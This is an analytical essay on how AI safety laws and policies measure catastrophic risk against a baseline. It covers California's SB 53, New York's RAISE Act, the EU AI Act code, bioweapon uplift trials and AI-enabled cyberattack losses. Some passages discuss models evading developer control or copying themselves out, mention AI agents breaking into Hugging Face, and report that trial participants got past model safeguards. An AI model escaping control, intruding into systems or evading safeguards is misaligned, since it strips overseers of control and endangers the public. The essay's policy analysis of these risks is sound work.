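California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

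- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risk from information that the public can get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", which means, roughly, any general-purpose AI model, including weak and open ones. A developer can therefore argue that its model only repeated a textbook, but not that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. The law thus uses a pre-AI baseline for information, which rules out the main argument for competitor clauses.

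The exclusion covers information that a model outputs, but it leaves out much of the help people fear from models. That help is interactive, such as working out why a particular experiment failed, and no textbook has that answer in similar form. The baseline may also change as websites publish more text written by models. A developer could argue that such a website is a source other than a foundation model, and a court that accepted this argument would let AI output back into the baseline.

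The part on cyberattacks works differently, because it excludes attacks with human oversight. If a gang asks a model to write software that locks up a hospital's computers, and its members choose the target and check each step, the attack falls outside the definition however much the model helped and however many patients die. The gang is still guilty of a crime, so California has in effect left this kind of misuse to the general law, as many critics of AI regulation recommend. The definition does cover attacks that an AI system carries out largely by itself, which have more in common with loss of control than with misuse. The conduct of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would qualify, but the damage was far too small to count.

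The exclusion for public information does not help a developer whose model evades control, because such a model does harm by acting, whether or not similar information was available elsewhere. The law also does not let a developer argue that other companies' models escape too. Much like Anthropic's policy, the definition includes a comparison for weapons but none for escape. However, SB 53 does not set a limit on how probable a catastrophe may be. Developers choose and publish their own thresholds, so a company can still use a post-AI comparison when it decides how much protection is enough.

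New York began with a different approach. The version of its RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage, that a model caused or "materially enabled". When a human attacker inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a substantial factor, the attacker's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented the harm.

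A substantial-factor test has no set baseline. If a model gave an attacker a recipe that any library held, a court might find that the model was a substantial factor because the attacker used it. California's exclusion would cover the same recipe. The New York bill was stricter on misuse in that respect, but it had no separate category for a model that evades control. Evading control counted only if the model then did something that would be a serious crime for a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments based on California's law.

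### Europe's moving frontier

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that is "specific to" their high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

On a strict reading, the definition of systemic risk uses a post-AI baseline. Suppose only the most advanced models can help a novice with a certain step in making a pathogen, and two years later a cheap open model can too. The danger is then no longer specific to the most advanced models, so it would no longer meet the definition. On a looser reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities if it arises from them, and it remains systemic after weaker models catch up. The looser reading fits the purpose of a safety law better, since it would be odd for the law to stop covering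 a danger because it had become more widespread.

The code of practice that accompanies the Act largely settles this for the companies that sign it. It lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.

But the code still uses comparison when it sets lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, such a model does not need independent external evaluation. To qualify, it must not bring materially different dangers, score higher on relevant benchmarks, or differ in any known way that could be expected to increase the risk.

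The reference model must normally have been through the code's full assessment, and the company must know a good deal about its design, behaviour and safeguards. Companies know this about their own models and can often find it out about open ones, but seldom about a rival's closed model. The code therefore avoids most of the guesswork that Williams and colleagues found in the competitor clauses. It makes a small exception for models that were on the market before the code appeared, which can serve as references without the full assessment.

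Comparing one model with another resembles the French rule for new tramways. The comparison makes sense for misuse, because a second model adds little risk if it helps attackers no more than a reference model they can already use. It makes less sense for loss of control, because a second model that is just as safe as the first is still one more system that could escape.

The code's security rules raise the same problem. A model is exempt from them if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download. This is reasonable protection against theft, since thieves gain little by stealing a model worse than one they can get for free. But the rules also guard against a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers. A more capable open model does not reduce the harm that an escaped model might do, or show whether that model is inclined to escape.

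### When the baseline is zero

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates baseline risk from historical rates and past cases, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Before modern AI, the risk that an AI system would escape its operators and resist recapture was about zero. Measured against a pre-AI baseline, a model's marginal risk of loss of control is therefore about equal to its total risk. A marginal test can give a different result from a test of total risk only if the baseline includes other developers' models.

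The AI researcher David Krueger argues against that kind of comparison in *marginal risk is bs*. Suppose a laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous has such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger says this obviously does not make their conduct acceptable, and that people do not usually excuse themselves for endangering lives by pointing out that others do it too.

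The example is convincing, but it is not quite an objection to marginal risk as defined above. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one causes a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%, and without the first laboratory it would be 1%. The first laboratory therefore adds 0.99 percentage points, almost exactly its own risk, and would fail a correct marginal assessment. The managers compare their laboratory with the other one and conclude that it is no worse, when they should ask how much it adds to the total. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that if one risky AI model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second could double the probability.

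Krueger's practical objections do apply to careful calculations. First, a developer can make any increase look small by reaching the same capability in smaller steps. Second, if ten companies each raise the risk by one point a month, the total rises by ten points a month. Limiting how fast each company may add risk could answer the first objection, though Krueger had not seen anyone propose this. Only a limit shared by all the companies would answer the second.

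One developer's marginal risk can also be small because the total risk is already very high. A commenter on the post imagines three developers, each with an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 90% chance that the first such system will do so. The probability of disaster is then about 89%, compared with 86% for two developers, so the third adds less than three points. Krueger had argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, each must account for a large share of the total risk. Krueger accepted in reply that this was too simple when risks are large, because one cause is enough for a disaster. Risks may also be correlated. If every developer uses the same flawed method, the first failure may mean that the others were going to fail anyway.

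Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that each of ten developers independently has a 20% chance of irreversibly losing control of a system. The probability that at least one does so is 89%. If one developer stops while the others continue, the probability falls to 87%, so each can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by less than three points. If all ten stop, it falls to zero. The ten separate reductions add up to only 27 points, so counting this way leaves most of the risk unattributed to any company.

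Whether a marginal test makes sense for loss of control depends partly on who is using it. For one company that cannot influence the others, the three points are the direct effect of its decision to stop. A company that expects to make the others safer by taking part may even conclude that continuing reduces the danger. Another commenter wrote, without endorsing the reasoning, that people work on advanced AI because they think their work improves the odds of a good future. Krueger replied that the criticism was aimed at the use of marginal risk as an official standard, which discourages developers from agreeing to stop together, rather than at individual motives.

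That reply is persuasive when applied to regulators. A regulator with authority over all ten companies can set a rule for everyone, so it does not have to take the other nine as given when it judges one. If it accepted each company's comparison with the rest, it would treat a danger it could prevent as unavoidable. For loss of control, it should therefore consider the total risk from all ten.

No regulator yet has authority over every frontier developer. A regulator that governed three of the ten developers and stopped all three would reduce the risk from 89% to 79%. Like a single careful company, it would leave most of the risk in place. Anthropic's policy therefore asks countries to harmonise their rules, including how much evidence of safety they require, so that they don't compete to be the most lenient.

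## How much AI adds to the risk of biological attack

For biological weapons, the consistency objection depends on uplift, the gain in a person's ability to do something with an AI system compared with the same person without it. Several teams have measured uplift by giving some people access to large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and others only the internet. Uplift in a test doesn't show how many deaths AI would add, since an attacker also needs a motive, money and luck. Forecasters and risk modellers have tried to estimate that number.

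### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran what was then the largest randomised trial of AI help with laboratory biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus, without using a dangerous one. The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

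The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the safety filters off. The group also got GPT-5 in August, about two weeks before the trial ended.

The main measure was the share of people who completed the three core tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group (4 of 77) and 6.6% in the internet group (5 of 76). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

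The trial is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The organisers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold benefit is therefore unlikely, though a modest one is likely, at least for novices using those models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

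Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and notebooks and found a cause for the result other than a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain only by practice. Many people had taken the result as proof that biology depends on such knowledge. One task began with a choice of materials that a person could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them finished the task. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their final attempt. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41% rather than 21%.

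The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial's finding still holds for 2025, but it is a poor guide to later models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for security.

A slow trial will always lag behind the newest models. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an essay for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers affordable, and people able to organise it were scarcer than money. Righetti proposes running a new trial about every six months.

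### Novices and experts at a computer

AI helps much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, for the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4.

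Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four question sets. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of them, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

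These are large effects, but answering questions is the part of the work that AI does best. The two studies used models of the same generation, so the difference between a fourfold gain and no clear gain probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. The difference also shows that a test score can mislead a company or regulator that treats it as a measure of danger.

Earlier trials fit this pattern only loosely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) includes in its comparison a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams planned attacks with or without AI, and the difference was not significant. An Anthropic trial with 30 experts that year also found no significant uplift from Claude 3. A later controlled trial found a ratio of 2.53 between people with Claude Opus 4 and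 people without it, and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These exercises differ too much in size and method to show a trend, but the older null results are weak evidence about newer models.

People with some training may gain more from AI than novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, people who have studied basic biology at university can ask more precise questions and better judge the answers.

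Most evidence about the newest models comes from system cards, the reports developers publish with their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two human trials, one on virology protocols and one on planning for a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, reports that participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the planning trial, the judges found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

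Later cards are less reassuring. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons. It judges that the model falls short of its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but says this judgement is much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judges, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help.

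In *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, outside reviewers examine Anthropic's reasoning about its next model, Mythos 5.1. They note that the company already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known weapons. They ask for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

Other developers have published less on this question. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) discusses extracts from OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those extracts cover what the model can do alone, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments or running a simulated laboratory workflow. Reflection tested people, but its trial was small and involved only planning. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared help from its model, Beam, with help from the Chinese model Kimi K3, and concluded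 that neither gives novices material uplift. The results were not statistically significant and included an extreme outlier. The trial also had no group without AI, so it could not measure what either model adds beyond the internet.

No published result therefore shows how much a 2026 model would help a novice in a real laboratory. The 2025 trial suggests a small effect, and the evidence since then suggests it has grown by an unknown amount.

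### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

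Most respondents had expected AI to pass the test after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already passed it. Taken literally, the survey implied that the risk had risen fivefold.

The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and hard to trick, and if the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. That figure depends on both the model safeguards and the screening, so the reduction can't be credited to developers alone.

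In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate. Virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, did best, predicting 8% and 16%.

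Respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%.

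So a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the forecast risk. Risk rises much less steeply with uplift here than the first survey suggested, and this result is easier to trust because the respondents had just seen how wrong their forecasts could be. The estimates still vary widely. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

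### A model of the lone attacker

Forecasts of this kind give a number but not the reasoning behind it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model whose assumptions anyone can inspect. The model covers the risk that an individual or very small group makes a known virus and causes an epidemic of at least 10,000 deaths. It excludes states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon.

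The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the education and money to try, the share who could make a virus in a working laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would want to in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people.

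| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make it, with an AI coach | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
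| Would try in a year, with an AI coach | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20% and the death toll of such an epidemic at 2.5 million. The yearly probability is about 0.15% with today's figures and about 1% with an AI coach.

The "AI coach" is a hypothetical system that passes two tests. In a three-month randomised trial, it must raise by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. It must also help them write an attack plan that a panel of security experts would call satisfactory. The Active Site trial, which was shorter and used easier tasks, found no such gain.

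AI would have to help people a great deal to add much to the risk, partly because most people give up. Righetti estimates that of those who spend a month on such a project, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. At present, nearly all the graduates who could succeed are among the few who persist, so a large effect would require an AI system to make ordinary people competent within a few months, before they give up.

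By the table's figures, the trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk today, although there are more than a hundred times as many graduates. With an AI coach, the graduates account for about 60%. Righetti also assumes that people would be twice as willing to try something that had become easier, which no laboratory trial could test. A good part of the rise comes from this assumption, without which the yearly risk with an AI coach would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

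Motive is the least certain quantity in the estimate. There are few past cases to count, police may not publish the plots they stop, and Righetti's range for trained biologists spans a factor of 100, from 0.03 to 3 per million. As a result, the 90% range for the yearly risk is 0.02% to 1.4% today and 0.15% to about 13% with an AI coach. These ranges overlap substantially, but an AI coach raises the estimate at any level of motive because the model multiplies motive by the coach's effect.

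Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's reasoning beforehand, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The consistency test in dollars

Righetti estimates that the AI coach would raise expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. American officials weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules using the value of a statistical life, which is roughly what people collectively pay to prevent one death. Righetti uses a figure of $8.75 million from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. At that value, the 12,000 extra deaths come to $105 billion a year, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion.

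This may be an underestimate. Righetti's death tolls are medians from thousands of simulated outcomes, and most of the expected loss lies in a few very bad ones. Simply multiplying the change in probability, 0.9 percentage points, by 2.5 million deaths gives 22,500 deaths and $197 billion.

We can apply the same method to the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks. If we raise the success rates of the graduates and the others in Righetti's model by that factor, and change nothing else, the yearly risk rises by about 0.013 percentage points.

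| Source of the estimate | Added yearly risk | Added deaths a year | Value at $8.75 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' uplift in Righetti's model | 0.013 points | 330 | $2.9 billion |
| AI coach, six expert reviewers | 0.4 points | 2,000 | $17.5 billion |
| AI coach, all eleven reviewers | 0.5 points | 6,000 | $53 billion |
| AI coach, Righetti's medians | 0.9 points | 12,000 | $105 billion |
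| AI coach, probability times deaths | 0.9 points | 22,500 | $197 billion |

The estimate in the top row is very uncertain. At the upper end of Hong and colleagues' range, a factor of 2.35, it would be about 1,400 deaths and $12 billion, and at the lower end AI would slightly reduce the risk. The estimate also assumes that AI gives no help to trained biologists, who were not in the trial and account for most of today's risk in the model.

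If a government values a life as it usually does, it can justify spending up to the amount in the last column, multiplied by the share of the risk that the safeguards remove. Suppose that safeguards on AI models cost $5 billion a year, including the legitimate research they obstruct, and remove nine-tenths of the added risk. They are easily worth their cost in every row about the AI coach, but not in the top row. A critic who calls them inconsistent with the government's usual value for a life is right if models still help about as much as they did in mid-2025, and wrong if models have come anywhere near Righetti's scenario.

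Nobody has published a good estimate of the harm that refusals do, which falls largely on biologists whose questions a model won't answer, but it seems to have been substantial. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic reduced that model's blocks on biology by about 85% to cut false alarms, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could be used for good or harm. If refusals delay a treatment that would have saved 400 people a year, they do more harm than all the added risk in the top row.

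Safeguards also protect only against people who would not simply use an unprotected model instead, so the result depends on the baseline as well.

### Pathogen research and gene synthesis

To test for equal risk instead of equal spending, we need an older source of the same hazard, one that governments allow. The closest candidate is research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, particularly experiments that make them more dangerous. An accident in such a laboratory could start the same kind of epidemic as an attack. This research is a better precedent than past attacks because governments permit and often fund it, and so accept its risk, whereas the risk of attack is what remains after they try to prevent it.

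Experts disagree about how large the risk is. Righetti lists assessments by Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) and Gryphon Scientific (2015) among the quantitative work on the subject, and notes that in 2015 Fouchier and Klotz used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions about laboratory accidents. A critic who cites one of these estimates as the accepted risk is taking a side in that dispute.

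The AI coach adds about 0.9 percentage points to the annual risk. If accidents in the world's pathogen laboratories together had a 0.9% chance each year of causing a comparable epidemic, a government that allowed pathogen research could not reject the AI coach on the level of risk alone. If the chance were 0.01%, the AI coach would add 90 times as much risk as the research.

Parry and colleagues' survey gives a rough ceiling on the risk from accidents. Its respondents' median estimate of 0.3%, later 0.2%, covers accidental and deliberate releases together, so by that estimate accidents alone cannot exceed it. Righetti's AI coach would then add at least three times the risk of all pathogen research, while the uplift from the 2025 trial would add less than a tenth of the ceiling. The comparison is crude because the survey asked about outbreaks that kill 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion, a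 higher threshold than Righetti's 10,000 deaths.

Commentators disagree about how well existing rules cover risky biological research. The virologist Angela Rasmussen writes in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026) that institutions, local and federal government, and sometimes international bodies regulate virology, and that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks." Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, a commentary on five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research, argues that American rules on risky research and on DNA orders leave too much uncovered, and that Anthropic blocked the five users voluntarily.

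If Rasmussen is right, requiring AI developers to control access to dangerous help would be similar to the restrictions virologists already work under. But if their research is under-regulated, as Gounder argues, its current risk is a poor standard for judging other risks.

Gene synthesis is a better example for the critics. Companies that make DNA to order are an older source of the same danger, and when Righetti wrote in 2025, governments had issued guidelines for screening orders but did not legally require screening. A law that forced AI companies to refuse dangerous requests, while DNA companies could choose whether to screen orders, would treat the newer source more strictly. That would be hard to defend by arguing that the DNA matters less, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs the DNA.

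The consistency objection is sound here, but it is a reason to tighten the rule for DNA, not to loosen the one for AI. DNA screening is one of the controls on physical steps that critics of strict AI rules themselves favour. It would also reduce risk that has nothing to do with AI, including some of the risk from trained biologists.

The hard question for the AI rule is what to do before anyone knows which row of the table applies. Righetti's essay for METR points out that good safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to prove the danger will have none ready when it gets that proof. If safeguards costing $5 billion a year would avert nine-tenths of a $105 billion loss, they are worth building, even without proof, once the chance that released models have reached the AI coach's level passes about 5%. Given what Anthropic now reports about its own models, it would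 be hard to argue that the chance is lower. The same arithmetic would not support a general ban on AI help with biology, which could easily cost more than the whole loss.

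## Cyberattack, where society already tolerates large losses

Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from trials and forecasts, because real attacks are rare. But criminals attack computers every day, and police forces record some of the damage, so a regulator can compare years and see roughly whether AI is making things worse. If it has been too lenient about ordinary cybercrime, it can find out and tighten the rules, which it may not get the chance to do after an engineered epidemic. The consistency objection should be strongest for cyberattacks.

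### The losses people already accept

Victims reported almost $20.9 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026). That is roughly $60 per person in the United States. At $8.75 million per life, the value Righetti used for epidemics, it is equivalent to about 2,400 deaths a year. The true total is higher, because many victims never report the crime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that puts the damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

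Little of the reported loss comes from breaking into computers. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that fraud accounted for almost 85% of it. IC3, the FBI centre that collects the complaints, reports the largest losses from investment scams ($8.6 billion), followed by scams that use business email to redirect payments ($3 billion) and fake technical support ($2.1 billion). Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is not among the ten costliest types. But the FBI's ransomware figure usually leaves out lost business and repairs, so a hospital that turned patients away for a month might add very little to it.

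American law does little to make software companies pay for these losses. No general federal statute requires a program to be secure before it goes on sale. Licences usually disclaim liability, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies whose security practices are unfair or deceptive, and makers of internet-connected medical devices must show the FDA how they will deal with security flaws. The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for insecure products, but no such law had passed when it left office.

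Europe is becoming stricter. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that sell software and connected devices to design them securely and keep fixing flaws after the sale. A new product liability directive lets people claim for injuries and property damage caused by faulty software, but not for money stolen from their bank accounts. Under the EU's 2024 timetable, the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start in December 2027, whereas the EU's duties for the most capable AI models started in August 2025. A critic could fairly call that new-risk bias, since the newer source of cyberattacks faced binding rules more than two years before most ordinary software.

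Governments seem to tolerate losses from cyberattacks much more deliberately than losses from epidemics. They do forbid fraud and hacking, so in one sense these losses are only crimes the police fail to prevent, like a city's murders. But legislators have known for decades that liability would push companies to write safer software, and most have accepted insecure software because it is cheaper and reaches the market sooner.

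### What AI adds

The FBI's 2025 report was its first to count complaints involving AI. FOX 5 NY's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the total as 22,364 complaints and $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion that year. Even if none of the $893 million would have been lost without AI, it would explain at most about a fifth of the rise. The count could be too low because victims often cannot tell that a voice or a profile was fake, and it could overstate AI's effect because some of the criminals would have succeeded by older methods.

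Apart from fraud, much of the public evidence comes from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues rely on company analyses when they report that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI tools in attacks. According to SC Media, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers it suspected of working for China had used its coding tool in a campaign against about 30 organisations. Such reports show that attackers use AI, but not how much it helps them.

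Governments have begun to warn of worse attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, estimated that serious AI-enabled attacks were months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies signed an open letter with a similar message, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Some of them sell security products, which gives them a reason to stress the danger.

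Murray and colleagues tried to put numbers on AI's contribution for SaferAI, a French non-profit. They built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur email fraud to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Because the four quantities multiply, the yearly loss would roughly double if AI raised each of them by 20%. Murray and colleagues found that none of the four consistently accounted for most of the increase.

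The baseline was attackers who use little or no AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, nine human experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks in two public tests of hacking skill. Language models, instructed to answer as experts, made these estimates for all nine attack scenarios.

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best models of October 2025, and rose most for amateur email fraud. They fell for espionage by leading states and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts predicted that unreliable tools would hinder already skilled attackers. Part of the fall is a statistical artefact, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's and cut off some of the highest losses.

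These results are a rough guide at best. The human experts expected larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would respond, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The AI models they tested are also more than a year old. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts assumed that AI could not yet help much with the most sophisticated steps, and they expected the danger to grow sharply once it could.

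That assumption no longer looks safe. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattack and said only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest abilities in that field.

### Repairing old software

Huber's substitution premise fits cybersecurity better than biology, because defenders can use flaw-finding models too. Let *A* be the yearly losses from attacks that a model makes possible, *L* the yearly losses through flaws that already exist, and *f* the share of those losses that repairs would prevent. Allowing the model changes total losses by

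*A* − *f* × *L*.

If *f* × *L* is larger than *A*, a ban on the model leaves people worse off.

There is good evidence that AI can find the flaws. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

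Repairing software flaws is much slower than finding them. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, the freely shared code on which much of the internet depends. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the software, including some that no outside firm had checked, and knew of repairs for 629, or about one in eight. That share should rise, since repairs take time, but a repair protects users only once they install it. Until then, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

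*f* therefore depends more on human labour than on access to better models. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and a law that paid for their time might prevent more losses than one that loosened or tightened the rules on AI.

A mathematical proof could save some of that labour because it can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found, whereas a repair removes only one. Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. A proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

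According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a simplified model of one kind of computer. Within those limits, the programs cannot crash or misuse memory. The proofs do not rule out other mistakes, such as letting the wrong person log in. Better software also would not stop most of the reported losses, since a perfectly secure browser will still display a fraudulent investment site.

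AI can help against fraud more directly. Anthropic says its Mythos Preview model helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

The substitution argument works well against a ban on developing such models and less well against limits on who can use them. Maintainers, banks and security firms can get access before the public, so defenders get much of the benefit before most attackers get the tool. Some defenders still lose out. According to SC Media, Anthropic admits that blocking suspicious use will create "friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". A large bank can apply for special access more easily than the one person who runs a rural hospital's computers, and the hospital may be the easier target.

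### Weaknesses in encryption

Some flaws are in the mathematics rather than the code. Public-key encryption, which protects web traffic and messages, depends on problems that mathematicians believe are too hard to solve in practice, though no one has proved this. In September, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might solve them.

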